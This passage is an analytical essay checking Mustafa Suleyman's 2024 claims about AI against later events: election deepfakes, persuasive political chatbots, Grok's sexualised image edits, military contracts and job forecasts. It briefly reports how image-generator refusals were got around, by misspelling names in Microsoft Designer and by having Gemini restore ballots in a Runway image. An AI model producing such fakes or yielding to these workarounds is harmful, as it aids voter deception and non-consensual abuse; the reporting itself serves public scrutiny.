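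Inflection, which Suleyman had offered Amanpour as an example of good conduct, did poorly. It didn't answer Warner or submit an update, and replied only to the Brennan Center. The Brennan Center (2025) judged that it met one commitment (assessing its models for risk), partly met six and did not meet one (educating the public). Suleyman had left by the time Warner wrote in May 2024, so this reflects more on the company than on him.

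The researchers found no direct evidence that AI disinformation changed the result of any major election in 2024. That doesn't show the accord worked, since few people may have tried very hard to mislead voters with AI, or voters may have ignored the fakes.

Safeguards had weakened by the US midterm elections of November 2026. The Brennan Center tested popular AI tools between February and August, then repeated the image tests in October. Ahmed (2026) reports in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that every tool tested on making fakes produced convincing ones, including a picture of someone stuffing ballots into a drop box and a government memo about millions of ineligible voters. Most chatbots failed to recognise the fakes, even their own.

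In October, images from Google's Gemini lacked the visible watermark they had carried in the spring. Meta AI made a fake executive order on postal voting that it had refused to make in April. ChatGPT, which answered the same prompts with cartoons, was the only one of six image generators to show real improvement, according to *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026). Democratic lawmakers complained that month that election safeguards were weakening, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Democrats warn tech firms of election security 'backsliding' ahead of midterms*.

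Some refusals were also easy to get around. When asked to show someone tampering with postal ballots, Runway's video tool replaced the ballots with ordinary letters. Ahmed's team then gave the picture to Gemini and asked it to put the ballots back, which it did. A single careful company isn't much of a choke point when competitors' tools will produce what it refuses to make.

### Chatbots that persuade voters

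Suleyman's rule for elections covered much more than impersonation. He said companies should stop AI from "promoting or advocating for a certain political party or an idea", a restriction the accord did not include.

David Rand, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues have since measured how persuasive such advocacy can be. Two months before the 2024 presidential election, they asked 2,306 Americans which candidate they were likely to vote for, then randomly assigned each to a text conversation with a chatbot promoting either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The researchers had instructed the chatbots to be polite and rely on facts. Waldron (2026) reports in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect of traditional advertisements in earlier elections. The pro-Trump chatbot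 moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards Trump. In similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, the chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points.

The chatbots persuaded people mainly by making many factual claims, and were much less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using facts. Most of the claims were accurate, but the chatbots promoting right-wing candidates made more false ones in all three countries.

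Participants knew that they were talking to an AI that would try to persuade them, and Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) cautions that the effect may not carry over to real politics. A voter first has to want a long conversation with a campaign's chatbot. But chatbots may change what people do as well as what they think. In the experiments in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), talking to a persuasive chatbot raised the share of people who signed a real petition by more than 10 percentage points.

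Suleyman's rule would forbid all of these chatbots, however honest they were. Companies have tried something similar. In January 2024 OpenAI suspended the developer of a chatbot that imitated Dean Phillips, although his supporters had commissioned it and it told users that it was an AI. Anthropic told Warner that it banned the use of its models for political campaigns and lobbying. These rules are workable because they apply to identifiable customers.

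A ban on promoting any political "idea" would be much harder to apply. Taken literally, it would stop a chatbot from arguing for a carbon tax when a student asked it to. It might also prevent useful corrections, because explaining why a claim about a rigged election is false means taking a side in a political argument. All six chatbots that Ahmed's team tested refused to endorse false claims of this kind, even under pressure. A narrower rule against undisclosed campaigning and impersonating real people would keep most of the benefit of Suleyman's version.

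### From Taylor Swift to Grok

The fake sexual images of Taylor Swift that Amanpour raised had spread on X about a week before the interview. One post drew more than 45 million views and stayed up for around 17 hours. X then took the crude step of blocking all searches for Swift's name for about two days, although it was supposed to have the technology to do better.

The news site 404 Media traced some of the images to a Telegram group. Its members used Designer, Microsoft's free image generator, and got around its filters by misspelling names and describing scenes indirectly. Microsoft tightened the filters. One of its engineers, Shane Jones, said he had found weaknesses in the underlying OpenAI model in December and had urged the company to act.

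Suleyman had told Amanpour that he could answer only for his own tools. Seven weeks later he was running Microsoft's consumer AI.

Sharing sexual deepfakes without consent became a crime in England and Wales on 31 January 2024, the day before the interview aired from London. The United States did not pass the Take It Down Act until May 2025. The act makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, whether real or made by AI, and requires platforms to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request. Civil liberties groups objected that false complaints could force platforms to take down lawful material, since the act has no procedure for disputing a request.

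Congress gave platforms until 19 May 2026 to set up their removal systems. Before that date, X was a good test of what a company would do voluntarily. In late December 2025, users discovered that Grok, the chatbot built into X, would edit photographs to undress people or put them in bikinis. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, and that around 23,000 of them appeared to show children.

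Grok's maker, xAI, first restricted image generation on X to paying subscribers, who could still create abusive images. Indonesia and Malaysia then blocked Grok, and Britain's regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation. On 14 January 2026 X said it had stopped Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing.

This is the hardest case for Suleyman's argument. X controlled both the tool that made the images and the platform where they spread, so no company was better placed to prevent them. X had also signed the election accord, but it acted fully only after governments had started to intervene.

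The Take It Down Act would have only partly helped Grok's victims, even if its removal rules had been in force. The rules let victims get an image taken down after someone publishes it, but don't require a company to stop its AI from making it.

### Military use

Suleyman had a stronger answer when Amanpour asked about weapons, because he could cite a promise he had helped to obtain. He said that when Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the founders made it a condition that Google could not use their technology for state surveillance, military purposes or lethal force. He had described a different condition to 80,000 Hours, that Google create an ethics and safety board.

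Other accounts suggest that Google agreed to both a ban on military use and an ethics board. Demis Hassabis told the journalist Steven Levy in 2015 that Google had agreed not to use DeepMind's technology for military or intelligence purposes. *The Economist*'s magazine *1843* reported in 2019 that a separate agreement gave an ethics board control over any human-level AI that DeepMind built. Google has not published the terms, so outsiders can't tell how strong the ban on military use was or whether it had an end date.

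The condition that Hassabis and Suleyman had negotiated did not last in practice. In 2018, after staff protested against a Pentagon project to analyse drone footage, Google publicly promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. *Time* reported in August 2024 that nearly 200 DeepMind employees had signed a letter that May asking the company to end its military contracts. Google dropped its 2018 promise on 4 February 2025. Hassabis co-wrote the post announcing the change, arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together on national security.

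OpenAI had begun to move in the same direction shortly before the interview. On 10 January 2024 it removed an explicit ban on "military and warfare" uses from its policies, while keeping a ban on using its tools to develop weapons or harm people. It said it wanted to allow work such as cyber defence with the Pentagon. By December it was working with the weapons company Anduril on defences against drones, and in June 2025 it won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million.

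Suleyman told Amanpour that he expected people to eventually use AI for military purposes, and that this would make war cheaper and more likely. People now do use AI for military purposes, but it is much harder to establish whether this has made war more likely.

Anthropic already worked with the American military, but wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions. When Anthropic kept its limits, the government designated it a supply-chain risk in early 2026, a label meant for suppliers that might endanger national security.

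Courts have disagreed about whether this was legal. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, a law firm, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a federal court in California found in August that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

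Suleyman's new employer, Microsoft, also faced protests. On 4 April 2025 one of its engineers, Ibtihal Aboussad, interrupted his speech at the company's fiftieth anniversary celebration. She accused him of profiting from war and Microsoft of selling AI to the Israeli military. Suleyman replied, "Thank you for your protest, I hear you." Microsoft fired Aboussad and another employee who had protested that day.

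In September 2025, however, Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military intelligence unit. *The Guardian* and its partners had reported that the unit was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft said that its terms did not allow mass surveillance of civilians, but it enforced this existing rule only after the journalists' reports.

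### Promises and laws compared

Companies mostly kept their promises when doing so did little harm to their business or when outsiders were checking. ChatGPT loses few customers by drawing cartoons of election fraud. Google stood to gain a large market by dropping its weapons pledge, and nothing in the pledge prevented it from doing so. Anthropic is the main exception, since it kept to its limits despite the risk of losing government business. One exception is weak support for a policy of relying on such promises, particularly when rivals are willing to take the contracts.

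Regulators sometimes acted faster than Suleyman expected. The FCC needed less than three weeks because it could apply an existing law. New legislation took longer, and its results have been uneven. California now requires companies to offer free tools for detecting images made by their AI, but the Brennan Center's researchers found that chatbots still couldn't recognise AI images after the law took effect. Kramer has also shown that a determined person can refuse to pay a penalty.

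For faked voices and images, the law still did somewhat better than company promises, mainly because a company can't abandon a legal duty when its strategy changes. Voluntary action is useful before regulation arrives, as Suleyman said, but it works best when a regulator is visibly preparing to act.

This reasoning doesn't apply to weapons, where the government is the customer. Suleyman's plan depends on companies setting limits and the state later making them binding. Anthropic set limits, and the executive branch punished it for them. The Pentagon can rewrite its own policy on autonomous weapons, so a lasting limit would have to come from Congress.

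## Jobs: a decade of help, then replacement

Suleyman gave a timeframe for his forecast about work, so it is easier to check than most of what he told Amanpour. According to PBS's transcript, he expected AI to be "labor augmenting" for the next decade, making workers more productive. In "the very long-term" it would replace them, because the same AI would learn to do their tasks "more effectively than a regular human". He predicted that the decade would be the most productive in human history, but thought most of the gains would go to owners of capital if governments left things to the market.

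Amanpour summed up Suleyman's answer as meaning there would be "a lot of new jobs created", and he said "Right", but he didn't forecast new jobs himself.

### What replaced workers should expect

Amanpour asked what would happen after that decade to the people AI replaces. Suleyman suggested asking employers to offer job shares, adding AI aides to existing roles, and creating new tasks in which people work with AI. He said workers would have to encourage the owners of capital to do these things, and regulators would have to start thinking about them.

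These are mostly ways to help people who still have jobs. Two people who share a job also share its salary, unless hourly pay goes up. An AI aide helps a worker only while the employer still needs that worker, and by Suleyman's account that need fades once AI does the tasks better. New tasks are more promising, since earlier technologies created a lot of work that nobody had foreseen, but they would have to be tasks that AI couldn't soon learn too.

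He also didn't explain why employers would agree. A company that can save money by replacing someone has little reason to create a job share instead, and workers have less bargaining power when a machine can do their work. On air he called redistribution "the age-old challenge" but proposed no tax or benefit. He would have answered her question better by repeating the argument in *The Coming Wave* for moving taxes from labour towards capital, partly to compensate people who lose out.

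### The IMF, UPS and Davos figures

Amanpour had introduced the subject by citing an International Monetary Fund (IMF) figure that AI would affect nearly 40 per cent of jobs. The IMF's *Gen-AI* (2024) does estimate that almost 40 per cent of global employment is "exposed" to AI, but this isn't a forecast of job losses. A job is exposed if AI could do, or help with, much of its work.

SiliconANGLE's *IMF* (2024) reports that the share is about 60 per cent in advanced economies, where more people do mental work. The IMF's economists then asked which of these jobs AI would probably complement, considering for example how serious a mistake would be and whether society would want a person to be responsible. Judges and telemarketers are both highly exposed, but AI is more likely to complement judges because few people would let a machine pass sentence. The economists concluded that AI might harm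 about half of the exposed jobs in advanced economies and make the other half more productive. The harm could include lower pay and slower hiring as well as layoffs. The IMF's head, Kristalina Georgieva, stressed that the analysis covered both possibilities, according to Silicon Republic's *More than 40pc of jobs will be affected by AI, says IMF* (2024). Amanpour accurately used the word "affect", but she cited the figure while asking about "wholesale layoffs", which could lead viewers to misread it.

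Her other example was the delivery company UPS, which had announced 12,000 job cuts two days before the broadcast. Its chief executive, Carol Tomé, told investors that 2023 had been a difficult and disappointing year in which volume, revenue and profit fell in all three parts of the business. Labour costs had also risen under a new union contract. The cuts, mostly of managers and contractors, were meant to save about $1 billion. Tomé mentioned generative AI and said she didn't expect the jobs to come back when business recovered. So technology was part of her reason for not refilling the posts, but UPS was cutting costs mainly because it was delivering fewer parcels.

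Suleyman's own figure is the weakest of the three. He said more than two-thirds of chief executives interviewed at Davos had concluded that AI was "fundamentally a labor replacing technology in the long-term". But in the best-known survey released there that January, by the accounting firm PwC, only a quarter of the 4,702 chief executives expected generative AI to reduce their workforce by at least 5 per cent that year. Roughly 70 per cent expected it to significantly change how their company creates value within three years, and a similar share thought most of their staff would need new skills. Suleyman may have misremembered one of these larger figures as a prediction that AI would replace workers.

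### "A capital form of labor"

Suleyman told Amanpour that AI "shifts value from labor to capital" because it is "a capital form of labor". When a company uses AI to do an assistant's work, the money that would have been the assistant's wage goes to whoever owns the software and the computers, as income from property.

Workers can lose ground in this way even while their pay rises. Suppose an economy produces 100 units of output, with 60 going to workers as wages and 40 to owners. AI then raises output to 120 and total wages to 63. Workers are 5 per cent better off, but their share of output has fallen from 60 per cent to 52.5 per cent. The owners' income has risen from 40 to 57, or more than 40 per cent.

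The total also doesn't show what happens to individual workers. If AI replaced ten of 100 workers, the remaining 90 would each earn about 17 per cent more, and the other ten would earn nothing. Amanpour was asking about the workers who are replaced.

The owners of AI might not keep so much. Competition could force down the price of AI, and customers would then get much of the benefit through cheaper goods and services. Suleyman expected AI to become cheap and to spread through open models, which should make it harder for any one company to charge a lot for it. But cheap AI would still compete with workers, and lower prices would do little to help those left without an income.

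He supported the argument by saying that wages had stagnated for four decades. US Bureau of Labor Statistics data partly support this. After inflation, the median full-time worker's weekly earnings rose by about a sixth between 1983 and 2023, or around 0.4 per cent a year. Measured from 1979, the rise was only about a tenth. Output per hour roughly doubled over the four decades, and labour's share of output fell by several percentage points. So "stagnation" is an exaggeration, but American pay grew slowly and fell well behind productivity. In Britain, where he was speaking, official figures show that real pay grew strongly until the 2008 financial crisis and hardly at all for the next 15 years, so the claim fits only the later period.

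### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Nearly three years into the decade in which Suleyman expected AI to help workers, there are signs that it is already reducing hiring in some occupations, though its effect is hard to separate from other causes.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) is the best-known evidence, and it concerns young people. The Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen analysed monthly records from ADP, which runs payrolls for millions of American workers. They compared occupations more and less exposed to AI, and adjusted for events that hit a whole company, such as a fall in sales. Since late 2022, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13 per cent relative to the least exposed. Older workers in the same occupations did not see a similar decline. The losses were concentrated in work that people tend to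 hand over to AI completely, rather than work they do with its help.

One would expect this pattern if AI were replacing beginners. But the researchers couldn't see which employers used AI, and the decline might instead have happened because software companies hired too many people during the pandemic and then faced higher interest rates. The decline persisted when the researchers left out technology firms, which makes that explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

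*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, found that chatbots had almost no effect on earnings or hours in Denmark. They surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations, linked the answers to official records of pay and hours, and compared people who had adopted chatbots with people who hadn't, before and after the technology arrived. Their results rule out average effects larger than 1 per cent on either earnings or hours. Users saved about 3 per cent of their working time. Chatbots had also created new tasks for around 8 per cent of workers, which modestly supports one of Suleyman's remedies.

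The Danish records end in 2024, before AI could do long pieces of work alone. The method would also miss any harm that fell equally on people who used chatbots and people who didn't, for example if employers advertised fewer jobs. Some employers may already be doing this because they expect AI to do the work soon. If so, forecasts like Suleyman's are themselves reducing the number of jobs.

The predicted most productive decade in history was hard to see in most companies' profits by early 2026. Angelo (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief gives it 18 months*, reported that profit margins at the biggest technology companies had risen by more than 20 per cent in the fourth quarter of 2025, while those in the broader Bloomberg 500 index had barely changed. The figures come from Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo Global Management. They don't refute a forecast about a whole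 decade, because profits are only a rough guide to productivity, and gains often lag behind a new technology because companies take years to reorganise around it.

### From ten years to 18 months

In February 2026, Suleyman gave a far shorter timetable in an interview with Roula Khalaf, editor of the *Financial Times*, according to TechSpot. He said AI would fully automate most white-collar tasks within 12 to 18 months, or by August 2027 at the latest. His examples were lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing staff. Two years earlier, he had told Amanpour that AI "gets things done, just like a project manager".

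Sceptics had plenty of evidence to cite. Angelo mentioned a Thomson Reuters report that lawyers, accountants and auditors were using AI for particular tasks, such as reviewing documents, with only marginal gains. He also noted that the consultancy Challenger, Gray & Christmas linked about 55,000 American job cuts in 2025 to AI, under 5 per cent of all the cuts it counted that year. His other example was a study by the evaluator METR in which programmers took about 20 per cent longer to complete tasks with AI, but it used tools from early 2025 and is weak evidence about current ones.

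Writers were still responding to the forecast months later. UTS (2026), a commentary on the Australian university's website, compared the forecast's reappearance in the business press that May to tabloid stories about giant sharks. In September, O'Connor (2026) argued in *A meeting a day keeps the robots away* that people who make such predictions underestimate what other people's jobs involve. Narayanan (2026) was not replying to Suleyman directly, but argued in *What will be left for us to work on?* that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work, though he expected future jobs to be radically different.

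Suleyman qualified the forecast in June. In Decoder's podcast interview *Microsoft’s AI chief says superintelligence is near, but won’t take your job*, he objected that he had said "tasks", not jobs. Automating someone's tasks, he said, "does not necessarily mean that the role goes away at all", since it could free people for work that needs judgement. Okemwa (2026) treated this as a reversal in *Microsoft AI chief backtracks on job loss fears*, which is a little unfair because Suleyman did say "tasks" in February. But the podcast's host made the good point that if AI does most of what lawyers do, being a lawyer will look totally different within a year. Suleyman replied that one could "quibble over the timelines", whether a few years or 20, but that more and more tasks and jobs would be automated.

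By December he was allowing slightly more time. Lichtenberg quotes him as expecting AI to exceed human performance on "many, if not most, digital knowledge work tasks", probably in 2027 and certainly by 2028.

These statements are consistent with one another if tasks are distinguished from jobs, but they conflict with the timetable he gave Amanpour. In that interview he linked replacement to AI doing tasks better than a regular human, which he put in the very long term. He now expects AI to reach that level in much of office work about four years after the interview. Even in January 2024, he gave a shorter timetable on a World Economic Forum podcast recorded around the Davos meeting. He said that AI able to act like "a mini project manager", and to invent, make and sell a product at a profit, would be cheap and widely available within five years.

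He could still be right about a decade of augmentation, but he would have to argue instead that people will keep their jobs for years after AI gets better at most of the tasks, perhaps because companies change slowly or because clients want a person to hold responsible. O'Connor and Narayanan make roughly this argument. Even then, young people looking for a first job may not benefit much, since an employer can keep all its existing staff and still stop hiring.
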